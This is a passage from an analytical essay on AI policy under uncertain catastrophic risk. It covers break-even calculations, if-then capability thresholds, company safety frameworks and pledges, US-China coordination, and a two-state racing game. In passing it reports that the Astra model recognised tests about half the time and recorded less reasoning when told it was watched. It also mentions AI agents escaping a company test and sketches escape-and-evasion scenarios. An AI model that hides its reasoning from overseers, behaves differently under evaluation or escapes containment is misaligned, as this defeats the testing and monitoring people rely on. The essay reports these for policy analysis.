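In terms of the table, Narayanan and Kapoor claim that resilience brings ordinary benefits greater than its cost. Suppose stronger defences against hackers and disease are worth 1.5 units even if AI never threatens anyone. Resilience is then better than no action at every level of risk, including zero. An official can rule out the no-action option without discussing p(doom), and people who put the risk at 0.1% can vote for the same budget as people who put it at 25%.

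One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor replied that policies should also be helpful on balance if the risk is high. Resilience passes that test in the table, but it may still be far too weak. It would lower a 25% risk of catastrophe only to 20%, while a slowdown would lower it to 10%.

The table may also overstate the benefit of resilience by assuming that it removes a fifth of the risk in every case. Someone may put the risk at 25% because she expects AI systems to overcome human defences. If she is right, hospitals and network security would remove less than a fifth of the risk. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes another danger that emergency planning could miss. People might gradually hand important decisions to AI systems until they could no longer take them back, without any sudden disaster to respond to.

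Sienicki and Sienicki nevertheless give a good reason to prepare for recovery. Many of the paths to extinction they consider require the failure to spread, people to fail to stop it, and the survivors to fail to recover. A government can work on those later steps even if it does not know how the failure would begin. But they warn that blocking one path may leave others open, and that several safeguards may share a weakness. For example, backup power does little for a hospital if its staff and suppliers depend on the same failed AI system.

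If resilience pays for itself, a government should adopt it with or without slowing AI development. The remaining dispute is whether to slow development too, and it is partly about how much that would reduce the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor fear that restrictions would concentrate AI in a few companies and leave society more fragile, so they would reject the assumption that a slowdown removes three-fifths of the risk.

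### Keeping options open and buying information

Option value is the benefit of being able to change a decision later, when more is known. The value of information is how much a decision improves, on average, if the decision-maker learns something first. A fact that would not change the decision has no value in this sense.

Suppose the official thinks that 0.1% and 25% are equally likely to be the true risk, and the slowdown costs 8. If she has to decide now, the slowdown is her best choice, with an average loss of 28.1. If she could first learn the true risk, she would take no action at 0.1% and slow down at 25%, and her average loss would be 24.2. Knowing the true risk is worth up to 3.9 units to her. If the slowdown cost 40, that knowledge would be worth only about 1 unit, because without it she would choose resilience, which does almost as well as the slowdown even at a 25% risk.

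Collecting information takes time, and developers may keep building more capable systems in the meantime. Suppose a free study would reveal the true risk, but waiting for the results would reduce the share of the risk that a slowdown could remove from three-fifths to two-fifths. The policymaker could also begin the slowdown during the study, at a cost of 2 units, and lift it if the risk turned out to be low.

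| Plan | Loss if risk is 0.1% | Loss if risk is 25% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down now, permanently | 8.2 | 48 | 28.1 |
| Study first, then decide | 0.4 | 68 | 34.2 |
| Slow down during the study, then decide | 2.4 | 48 | 25.2 |

Studying first is the worst plan on average, even though the study is free, because the best response has become weaker by the time the study produces the right answer. Slowing down during the study is best on average and also under minimax regret, since its largest regret is only 2. Even if the official doesn't think the two estimates are equally likely, slowing down during the study beats studying first as long as she gives the 25% estimate at least a one in eleven chance of being right.

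That result depends on being able to lift the slowdown. If the restrictions became permanent whatever the study found, the third plan would be no better than the first. A slowdown may also do irreversible damage, for instance if skilled researchers leave the country. And it could delay the study if the only way to learn how dangerous more capable systems are is to build and test them. Both acting and waiting can close off options, so Sunstein's principle about irreversible harm doesn't always favour caution.

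Some choices are much easier to reverse than others. A company that keeps a model private can publish it next year. Once it has published the model for anyone to download, it can't recall the copies, even if researchers later find that the model helps people make weapons. A delay therefore has some option value, though users lose the model's benefits in the meantime. The delay is useful only if someone spends the time testing the model and no rival publishes an equally capable one.

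Waiting for more evidence makes most sense while the danger is still some way off. Axios noted in September 2026 that, according to that year's International AI Safety Report, current systems could not cause humanity to lose control. That finding would support a period of study, but it describes the systems the report's contributors could assess, and a two-year study has to be useful for the systems of 2028. If the official expects to see clear warning signs while a slowdown would still work, she can wait and agree in advance on which signs would trigger it. If the first clear sign might be the catastrophe itself, she would have to decide with the estimates she has now, because better evidence could come too late for a slowdown.

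## Tying action to observable thresholds

An official who plans to slow AI development only when warning signs appear has to write those signs down in advance. An if–then commitment names an ability and the precaution required once a system shows it. For example, if a model can guide someone with a basic science degree through making a biological weapon, its developer must secure it against theft and misuse before releasing it. Mengesha and colleagues compare the tests behind such rules to tripwires, because nobody has to predict when a system will gain the ability.

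People who disagree about the risk of catastrophe can often accept the same rule. Someone who doubts that AI will ever be able to help build a weapon can accept a rule triggered by that ability, because she expects it never to take effect. Someone who expects the ability to arrive next year but thinks it will do little harm is harder to persuade, because the rule would soon require a precaution she considers useless.

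### Risk, capability and incident thresholds

A risk threshold is a tolerated probability of harm. American aviation guidance allows each type of failure that could destroy an airliner to occur about once in a billion flight hours. The American nuclear regulator's benchmark for damage to a reactor core is one accident in 10,000 years of a reactor's operation, or about one a century across the country's 94 or so reactors. Engineers can support such figures by testing parts. If three independent controls each fail once in 1,000 hours, all three will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. Engineers need to check that the controls are independent, since one fire might disable all three.

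AI developers have no comparable failure rates. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) quotes other researchers' view that machine learning lacks agreed standards for quantifying catastrophic risk. Applying a risk threshold to AI therefore leads back to the dispute over p(doom). Britain's National Security Risk Assessment, for instance, leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or less likely than 1 in 100,000 a year. The sceptical group's 0.1% chance of catastrophe by 2100, spread evenly over the years from 2026, is about 1 in 74,000 a year. That is just above the likelihood cutoff, but half that estimate would fall below it, and nobody can estimate the risk to within a factor of two.

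A capability threshold relies on test results, and the testers must try hard to draw out everything the model can do. Using a threshold still requires judgments about probability. Whoever sets it must judge that harm beyond it is likely enough to justify the precaution, and whoever interprets a test that finds nothing must judge how likely the test was to miss something. Suppose testers think there is an even chance that a model has a dangerous ability, and that their test would detect the ability 80% of the time if the model has it. If they find nothing, there is still a one in six chance that the model has the ability.

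An incident threshold is triggered by an event, such as a model breaking into a company's computers. Somebody has to notice the event, report it and trace it to the AI. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* describes how other fields handle this. International health rules set time limits for reporting outbreaks, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has a standard vocabulary for classifying nuclear incidents. AI incidents are harder to classify. If a model copies itself onto outside computers but then fails to improve itself, officials could call it a minor fault or a near miss, depending on how likely they think the incident was to get worse.

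Incidents persuade people. Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* attributes the change in the slowdown debate partly to unexpected behaviour by existing models. In 2023 Amodei saw little sense in slowing down, but by September 2026 he thought that current systems provided much more evidence of how AI can fail. However, somebody may get hurt if policymakers wait for incidents before acting.

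### OpenAI's "Critical" finding

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, has two main capability levels. METR quotes them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve companies' policies. A model at the High level significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and OpenAI must put safeguards in place before releasing it. A model at the Critical level could create a new kind of threat, and it needs safeguards even during development. In cybersecurity, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a Critical model with the right tools and access can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

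OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that on 7 August 2026, based on expert assessments and test results, the company could not rule out that its coming model, Astra, had reached the Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused internal work that fell short of stricter security requirements. On 1 September the company concluded that Astra was Critical, its first model to reach that level. Two days later it released GPT-6 Astra broadly.

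The release was consistent with the rule, which called for safeguards rather than a permanent halt. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company significantly strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions by the model. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the company also planned to restrict access to the strongest cyber tools. The safeguards can wrongly flag ordinary users' legitimate work as misuse and block it, even when it has nothing to do with cybersecurity.

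This is some of the best evidence that if–then rules can change what a company does. OpenAI acted when it could not rule out the danger, before confirming it. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, from the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, calls OpenAI's decision to pause its biggest training run for a few weeks expensive and admirable. But OpenAI also wrote the threshold and decided when its safeguards were good enough. The threshold was also not the only pressure on the company. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both the attack on Hugging Face and the early evidence about Astra as reasons for stronger safeguards, so outsiders can't tell how much the threshold would have achieved alone.

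80,000 Hours adds that Astra could tell around half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. By this account, the testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether the model was safe. These problems weaken the Critical finding less than they would weaken a reassuring one. A model can hide an ability but can't demonstrate one it lacks, so a successful attack is good evidence even if the model knew about the test. Good behaviour is much weaker evidence when the model has recognised the test.

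### Anthropic's findings and its dropped pledge

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. In its June 2026 system card (a safety report) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the company wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that the model had not crossed CB-2. These statements are compatible because a model might speed up work on weapons that experts already know how to make. But outsiders have to trust Anthropic's judgement about where to draw the line between help with known weapons and help with novel ones.

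An earlier version of Anthropic's policy had the same difficulty. At one level a model could "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make and use such weapons, and at the next it could "substantially uplift" the programmes of moderately resourced states. No test score directly shows whether a model's help is "significant" or "substantial". Microsoft defends qualitative thresholds as more flexible while the science is still developing. OpenAI's biological threshold at least has a fixed baseline, because it is based on how much a model helps a novice beyond the tools available in 2021. If testers compared each model only with the one before, every improvement might look too small to matter.

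Stating a threshold as a number does not make it binding. xAI's policy has numerical thresholds, but Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine AI companies, found no procedure linking a breach to a release decision.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the most demanding part of its policy, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The company had previously committed to stop training a model that reached a given threshold unless it could be certain of safety. The new policy allows more flexible responses. One executive said unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead".

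This argument is partly right. If five companies are equally likely to build the first dangerous system and one stops, the danger falls by a fifth at most, and not at all if the others take its place. The company that stops loses its customers either way. But Anthropic had rivals when it made the pledge, and a promise to stop is useful mainly when stopping would hurt the company. Outsiders could also have checked whether Anthropic had stopped training, which is easier than checking whether a flexible response was adequate.

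Other clauses make one company's precautions depend on another's. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards, and Anthropic reserved a similar right before it changed its policy. If every company had such a clause and used it, the least careful company would set the standard for the rest.

### The claim about nine of twelve companies

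The Business Times' *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us* claims that nine of the twelve leading AI companies set thresholds and then moved the goalposts as competition grew. The count matches METR's December 2025 comparison, in which nine of twelve published policies had capability thresholds, but that comparison does not report that the nine companies changed their thresholds. The twelve are companies that had published a policy, not the twelve leaders, and they include the smaller firms Magic and Naver but not DeepSeek or Alibaba.

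The second half resembles a finding by the Future of Life Institute, whose reviewers complained of a "moving goalpost". They were describing four companies that had weakened or dropped their pledges to pause.

| Companies | Capability thresholds, December 2025 | Conditions for halting development, December 2025 | Pledge to pause, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta | Yes | Yes | Weakened or dropped |
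| Magic, G42, Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Not graded |
| xAI | Yes | No | Not among the four |
| Amazon | Yes | No | Not graded |
| NVIDIA | No | Yes | Not graded |
| Cohere, Naver | No | No | Not graded |

The newspaper probably merged the two findings. The documents support the narrower claim that four of the five companies on both lists retreated from promises to pause. That is still a poor record, and the four include the three with the highest safety grades. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) cautions that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Those views could well affect the grades, but they matter less when judging whether a company has changed its written policy, because anyone can check that by comparing versions.

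### Estimating narrower harms

An official can attach numbers to smaller harms with more confidence. The analyst writes a scenario, multiplies the probabilities of its steps, as forecasters do for losing control of AI, and then multiplies by the loss. Here is an invented example for AI-assisted attacks on hospital networks:

| Quantity | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Serious attempts each year | 20 |
| Attacker gets past the AI model's safeguards | 30% |
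| Attack then enters a network | 20% |
| Attack then spreads before anyone stops it | 25% |
| Average loss from an attack that spreads | $400 million |

The first four figures multiply to 0.3 successful attacks a year, so the expected loss is $120 million a year. A safeguard that halved the 30% would save $60 million a year on average, which a regulator could compare with the safeguard's cost. The regulator could also check the steps against insurance claims and security tests, and correct them every year.

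Past losses can still mislead her. Suppose 99% of successful attacks cost $100 million each, and 1% shut down hospitals across a continent and cost $30.1 billion each. The average is still $400 million, but three quarters of it comes from the rare attacks. In ten years she would expect about three successful attacks, with a 97% chance that none would be one of the rare ones. If none were, she would estimate the expected loss at about $30 million a year, a quarter of the true figure.

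Carpenter and colleagues call the habit of treating the worst past event as the worst possible one the Lucretius problem. They think it is especially serious for AI, because analysts have yet to imagine many of the ways it could do harm, let alone estimate their probability. Their remedy, which they call dark speculation, combines scenario writing with insurers' methods:

1. An agency writes a detailed story of a catastrophe, with its actors, their actions and the order of events.
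2. Insurance underwriters estimate how likely it is and how much it would cost.
3. The underwriters also revise their estimates in light of real events.
4. The agency combines the results into an updated estimate of the risk.
5. It publishes the story and the estimate.
6. It writes another story, and the process begins again.

The model for this is an American programme on terrorism insurance. The government asked insurers what they would lose if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium over central Atlanta, and specified the street corner, the amount of explosive and the wind direction. No such attack had ever happened. In one of Carpenter and colleagues' scenarios, a terrorist uses AI to design a nerve agent and releases it on the New York subway.

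Their mathematical model treats catastrophes as random jumps in losses. For each type of event, the expected loss per year is

λ × ξ,

where λ is the average number of events a year and ξ is the average loss from each. A new scenario can add a type of event that the record does not contain. Carpenter and colleagues find that the process works better if the people who write the stories are independent of the people who price them, presumably because authors tend to believe their own stories.

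The Atlanta exercise is only a partial precedent, because insurers were asked mainly for ξ, the loss, which they can work out from the buildings and workers they cover. Dark speculation also requires λ, and underwriters have no claims history for AI-designed nerve agents from which to estimate it. Psychologists have also found that adding detail to a story can make it feel more probable, even though each added detail makes it less probable. An attack on one particular street corner has almost no chance of happening, so the underwriters need to price the whole class of similar attacks. The stories may be most useful for finding gaps, such as nobody checking who uses a university laboratory at night.

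### From measurable losses to extinction

Many scenarios in which AI takes control from people include the early steps of a cyberattack, in which a system gets past safeguards, enters protected computers and escapes notice. If tests showed that AI had become twice as likely to manage those steps, a forecaster who multiplies the probabilities of the steps should double her estimate of extinction, other things being equal. The sceptical group's estimate would rise from 0.1% to 0.2% and the concerned group's from 25% to 50%, which is still a 250-fold difference. The groups disagree mostly about what happens afterwards, such as whether governments could stop the system, and hospital insurers' claims provide no evidence about that.

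Adding extinction to the same table of losses would also make the table less useful. At the $3,400 trillion used earlier for the death of every American, a one in a million annual chance of extinction adds $3.4 billion a year, about 28 times the expected loss from the hospital attacks. Changing that guess to one in ten million would alter the total by far more than a decade of careful work on cyber losses could. The official should keep the extinction estimate separate, because it is weaker and would obscure what she knows about cyber losses.

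### Milestones as early warning

A threshold has to trip early enough for the precaution to be ready. Suppose an official thinks AI will become dangerous when it can complete tasks that take a person 160 hours, and the safeguards will take a year to build. If the length of task that AI can manage doubles every d months and the safeguards take L months, she should start at

160 ÷ 2^(L/d) hours.

If the doubling time is four months, she should start when AI can manage 20-hour tasks. If it is seven months, she could wait for 49-hour tasks. If she assumes seven months and the true figure is four, she will have about seven months to build safeguards that take twelve. Forecasters have tended to underestimate AI progress, so she should guard against this mistake. She can use this rule without forecasting catastrophe, but she still has to forecast AI progress, which she can check every few months.

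A threshold can also lie beyond what the test can measure. If the test's longest task takes 16 hours, it can't show whether a system has reached 20, and the Future of Life Institute notes that AI systems have increasingly reached the top of such tests. A policy can also have too few thresholds. Critical is the highest level in OpenAI's framework, so a successor to Astra with far greater hacking ability would cross no further cyber threshold. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI addresses this by asking companies to define measurable tiers for each systemic risk, including at least one the model has not reached.

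Testers therefore have to replace their tests from time to time, which gives a company a chance to choose easier ones. A public record of changes reduces that risk. OpenAI's system card for Astra (2026) has a log of later edits. OpenAI reports in the 22 September entry that it updated some alignment tests and added Astra's results on the new versions.

Some milestones are too vague to trigger action. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed having the option to pause AI development together with their rivals. The Future of Life Institute points out that such proposals do not define what would start or end the pause, or who would decide. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Outsiders can't observe that condition, because it depends on what the company believes. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), the blogger Zvi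 Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

Uncertainty about where to set a threshold also weakens cooperation. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* cites experiments in which players had to contribute to a common fund to prevent a climate disaster. When they did not know how much would be enough, cooperation collapsed, even among players who wanted it to succeed. An AI company that is unsure where the danger starts, and whether its rivals would stop there, has a similar reason not to cooperate.

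One remedy is to make it expensive to abandon a threshold. The same paper proposes a public registry where companies and government agencies would file their if–then plans, possibly with a bond they would forfeit if a trigger was met and they did nothing. The bond would have to be large, since a leading AI company can lose a great deal of business from a few weeks' delay. Another remedy is legislation. Amodei wants laws on testing and outside evaluators, and a speed limit to stop AI systems from taking over the work of improving themselves. California already requires large developers to publish their thresholds and comply with their own frameworks, but each company still sets its own thresholds.

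## Building international coordination without an agreed estimate

A law on testing, or a bond that a company forfeits, works only on companies that a government can reach. California can hold a company in San Francisco to its own safety plan but has no power over one in Hangzhou. Supporters of international coordination want checks and brakes that work across borders, and they don't want to wait until governments agree on how dangerous AI is. Their argument has four steps:

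1. Governments hold different estimates of the risk and are unlikely to agree soon.
2. No government can lower the risk alone, because a system built elsewhere could harm its people too.
3. Shared information about incidents, inspection of AI developers and a working method for slowing development would be useful under many estimates.
4. Governments should therefore build these things now, and decide later whether to slow down.

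GZERO Media describes the American government as intent on beating China, and the Chinese government as less worried about doomsday than about foreign espionage and keeping the Communist Party in control.

The second step is roughly right but too strong. Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* points out that malfunctioning AI and engineered viruses would not stop at borders. But the United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, compared with 15% for China and 5% for the European Union, according to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026). An American slowdown would delay the most advanced systems for a while even if no other country joined. However, the United States would bear most of the burden, and the delay would end when others caught up.

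The argument depends mostly on the third step. The Korea Times article opens with Hinton's 10–20% estimate, but its main recommendations are checks against secret development, independent assessment of dangerous abilities, and joint monitoring of incidents with plans for a crisis. These would make as much sense if the estimate were 2%. Preparing a way to slow or stop AI development is also much less disruptive than using it. But once governments have one, they will argue about when to use it, and that argument will be partly about probabilities.

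### Yudkowsky's alternative question

Eliezer Yudkowsky puts the chance of extinction above 95%, but he wishes people would stop trading p(doom) figures, which he says now work like astrological signs. In a thread on X, reproduced in *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, he argues that a useful estimate would be conditional on what people do, and that two people with the same figure may have very different ideas of how the world works. He also thinks that most people lack the training to state such a probability meaningfully, and that forcing rough intuitions into numbers may distort them.

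He would rather people asked one another, "What is the minimum necessary and sufficient policy that you think would prevent extinction?" A minister would learn more from the answers "nothing", "inspectors in every large data centre" and "a permanent worldwide halt" than from three estimates of the probability of extinction. People may also find it easier to agree on a policy than on a belief. One commenter had been arguing with another man about the value of free speech without making progress. When he described the rules he wanted for social media, he found that the other man wanted much the same ones.

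Other commenters raised several objections to Yudkowsky's question:

- It doesn't specify whose policy. A treaty, an American regulation and an order to the staff of the leading laboratories would have different contents.
- It seems to require a single measure, when several weak ones might be enough together. Another commenter replied that a package of measures is also a policy, which seems right.
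- The word "minimum" invites people to do as little as possible.
- Someone more worried about other threats to humanity might answer that governments should do nothing about AI, or even speed it up.
- The word "prevent" treats survival as a yes-or-no matter, although a policy might leave a 50%, 10% or 1% risk.

The last objection is the most serious because it reintroduces probabilities. A defender of the question compared it to asking how to fix a door, where nobody complains that a new hinge will only probably work. A critic replied that it was closer to asking in 1920 for the minimum policy that would stop Germany from invading France in the next 50 years. The critic's comparison is better because carpenters have fixed many doors, but nobody has dealt with superintelligence. One suggestion was to aim for a risk from AI no higher than the background risk of nuclear war. This defines "prevent",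 but someone still has to estimate both risks.

The answers also depend on technical beliefs. One commenter would want a permanent halt, enforced by the United States and China, if building AGI takes far more computing power than today's models use. He thought perhaps no policy could work if a training run costing less than $50 million were enough to build it. An official can keep the useful part of Yudkowsky's question by asking how much a specific policy from a specific government would lower the risk, and why.

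### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development, in which AI systems improve AI, but they did not ask anyone to slow down. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* summarizes their reasoning that no company or country can slow things down alone. The signatories blamed the "intense competitive pressure" that each faces, as quoted in Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*.

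Mowshowitz strongly endorsed the request and stressed in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that it was about preparing for future coordination. An employee who puts the risk at 1% and one who puts it at 50% could both sign it. The drawback of that breadth is that the signatories did not say what should trigger a slowdown.

A single government can already slow its own companies. Fortune (2026) reported that two Anthropic models had been unavailable for several weeks because of American export controls, and that officials had forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. It also reported that the administration was acting with few rules and little transparency. The signatories want a way for several countries to slow down together.

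The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, published *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist, Khan and colleagues), whose proposals are meant to appeal to people with different views of the danger from AI. Two of the proposals aim to create "option value" for cooperation. In one, the American government would use its dialogue with China to write joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare verification measures. In the other, countries with national AI institutes would work together on verification technology.

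### Amodei's three steps

Amodei goes further than the letter, because he wants companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly now. His plan has three steps, which governments and companies need not take strictly in order:

- Each leading company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of continuing access that employees have. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.
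- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Amodei warns that some of this is legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as that is possible, while taking seriously how hard it is to check compliance.

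The other steps depend on the evaluators, because a rival has little reason to trust a promise that nobody can check. Embedding evaluators is also the step that has advanced furthest. Amodei wrote in his second essay that by November Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and that the White House's voluntary accord with AI companies had advocated similar steps. OpenAI had also promised to admit evaluators.

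The step involving China is harder to achieve. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei wants to combine coordination with restrictions on selling China advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and with stronger protection against model theft and unauthorised distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. The Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, called his plan an attempt to hold back China's AI and exclude the country from global governance. Whatever the newspaper's motives, a government is less likely to accept a slowdown that would leave it permanently behind.

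### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

The US and Chinese governments have so far agreed to talk about AI. Their officials discussed it during trade consultations in September, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Days later, during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The White House told reporters that it would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The governments also agreed on a channel for warning each other about AI incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

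An emergency channel between the American and Chinese governments could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. Suppose AI agents escape from an American company's test, as OpenAI's did in July, and break into a Chinese power company. Beijing might mistake this for an attack by the American government and retaliate. A prompt call could avert the retaliation if Chinese officials believed it. Even someone who puts the risk of extinction at zero would have reason to want the channel. However, it would do little to stop a company from building a system that nobody can control.

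US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described wider aims for the US-China AI dialogue in a speech before the next summit. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reported that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping them under human control. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reported that he planned to advance the dialogue at the summit in Shenzhen.

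Trump and Xi met there on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent later told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made using AI. But no written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. ("SI", for superintelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI.) BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) claimed a broader agreement, but VOA's account doesn't mention one. An official should not rely on that claim unless one of the governments publishes a text.

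It is unclear whether officials held the separate exchange due by November or whether the leaders' conversation replaced it. That conversation lasted about an hour and also had to cover trade, Taiwan and Iran. Three days earlier, the United States had restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, a move the Chinese government opposed. At the regional summit in Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the two leaders expect to meet again in Miami in December.

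### A treaty to halt work towards superintelligence

The most demanding proposal is a treaty under which countries would stop trying to build superintelligence until they could do so safely. Researchers have drafted the full text of an example agreement, with a plan for reaching it in stages and methods for locating the world's existing AI chips. The chips matter because companies now need huge numbers of them to train the most advanced models. Inspectors who knew where the chips were could check what their owners used them for, much as nuclear inspectors keep track of uranium.

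This would work only while dangerous systems need a lot of chips. If better methods allowed someone to train one in an ordinary office, inspectors would have to watch far more places, and governments would be tempted to restrict research itself. The treaty also has little official support. Amodei calls a halt "both infeasible and undesirable", and Trump's remarks in Shenzhen rule one out for now. Some American legislators disagree. After the Shenzhen summit, Representative Yassamin Ansari called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.

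### Which proposals need a high estimate

Break-even probabilities show how much the proposals differ. The table uses the earlier figure of $3,400 trillion for the death of every American, or $10 million a life. The costs and effects are invented. The two cheaper measures run for ten years, and the other two are assumed to delay medical advances that would save a million American lives a year.

| Proposal | Assumed cost | Assumed share of risk removed | Break-even probability |
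|---|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | $10 million a year | 0.1% | 0.003% |
| Evaluators and tools for slowing down | $1 billion a year | 1% | 0.03% |
| Two-year slowdown | Two million lives, or $20 trillion | 20% | 3% |
| Ten-year halt | Ten million lives, or $100 trillion | 50% | 6% |

On these assumptions, someone who puts the risk at 0.1% should support the channel, the evaluators and the tools, but not the slowdown or the halt. Someone who puts it at 25% should support all of them, at least compared with doing nothing.

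The last two figures depend heavily on what AI would otherwise achieve. If it would save only 100,000 American lives a year, the slowdown would break even at 0.3% and the halt at 0.6%. People who expect large benefits from AI therefore need a much higher p(doom) to support a halt than people who expect little from it. Two governments could agree completely about the danger and still disagree about the treaty because they expect different benefits from AI.

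### A game between two states

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares AI companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, though both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Whether two governments are in the same position depends on how dangerous they think AI is.

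Suppose that each of two states can either restrain its AI companies or let them race. If both restrain them, each state gets a payoff of 6. If only one lets them race, it gains a lead and gets 10, while the other gets 0. If both let them race, neither gains a lead and each gets 4. Racing also adds a probability r of a catastrophe that would lower each state's payoff by 100, and r is the same whether one state races or both do.

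| | The other state restrains | The other state races |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 6 | −100r |
| **Race** | 10 − 100r | 4 − 100r |

If a state expects the other to show restraint, it gets 6 by doing the same and 10 − 100r by racing alone, where r is the added risk. These payoffs are equal when r is 4%, so a state gains by breaking mutual restraint only if it believes the added risk is below 4%. At 2%, for example, racing alone gives it 8, so it will break an agreement that nobody checks. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each state gets only 2 if both race.

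A high estimate removes the temptation to cheat but doesn't stop a race that has already begun. If the other state is racing, a state gets 4 − 100r by racing too and −100r by stopping, so racing is better by 4 whatever the risk r. Stopping alone doesn't reduce the danger here because the other state's companies still create it. At 10%, both states get −6 if they race and 6 if they both stop, while a state that stops alone gets −10. If a second racer added to the danger, it would gain by stopping once its own contribution exceeded four percentage points.

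Two frightened governments can therefore race because neither trusts the other. Let t be the probability that the other state will show restraint. Restraint is then the better choice when

t × r > 4%.

A government that believes the risk is 25% needs to be only 16% sure of the other government. At 10% it needs to be 40% sure, and at 5%, 80% sure.

Verification helps by giving each government a reason for that trust, and it also makes cheating less profitable. Suppose that inspectors catch a cheat with probability q, early enough for the other state to start racing too. The cheat's average payoff falls to 10 − 6q − 100r, so restraint holds when the believed risk is above

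4% − 6% × q.

If inspectors catch half of all cheats, the threshold falls from 4% to 1%. If they catch more than two thirds, no state gains by cheating, even if it thinks there is no risk. This is the strongest argument for putting institutions first, because good enough inspection can sustain an agreement between governments that disagree about the danger.

Without verification, whether each government keeps the agreement still depends on its own estimate of the risk. Suppose one government believes that the added risk is 2% and the other believes it is 10%. The less worried government would get 8 by cheating, which is more than it would get by complying, so it has no reason to keep its promise. The more worried government can predict this and will race too, because it would get −6 by racing and −10 by complying alone. The lower estimate therefore determines the outcome for both. If inspectors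 would catch cheating half the time, the less worried government would get only 5 by cheating and would keep the agreement.

The other payoffs also depend on what each state believes. A president who thinks that whoever wins AI wins everything might value a lead at 30 instead of 10, and would then cheat at any risk below 24% unless someone was checking. For a state that is behind, restraint may be worth only 3 because it would lock in the other side's lead. Without checks, that state would cheat at any risk below 7%. Chip restrictions could lower the value of restraint for China in this way, so an agreement might need to offer it something in return, such as a share of the medical benefits.

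In his doctoral dissertation at the University of Toronto, the political scientist Nathan Sears argued that nuclear weapons, climate catastrophe and AI have created "survival interdependence", in which each state's survival depends more and more on what other states do, whether or not it recognises this. He proposed existential security, the protection of humanity's survival, as a goal alongside national security and human security. He warned that treating an existential threat as a matter of national security can make it worse. In the game, a government that looks only at its lead over its rival sees the 10 it gains by racing and overlooks the 100r that everyone loses, itself included.

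Sears gives governments a reason to count the shared danger, but the idea of existential security doesn't include an estimate of how large that danger is. A government could accept everything he wrote, put the added risk at 1%, and still get 9 instead of 6 by racing alone.

### The case against coordination

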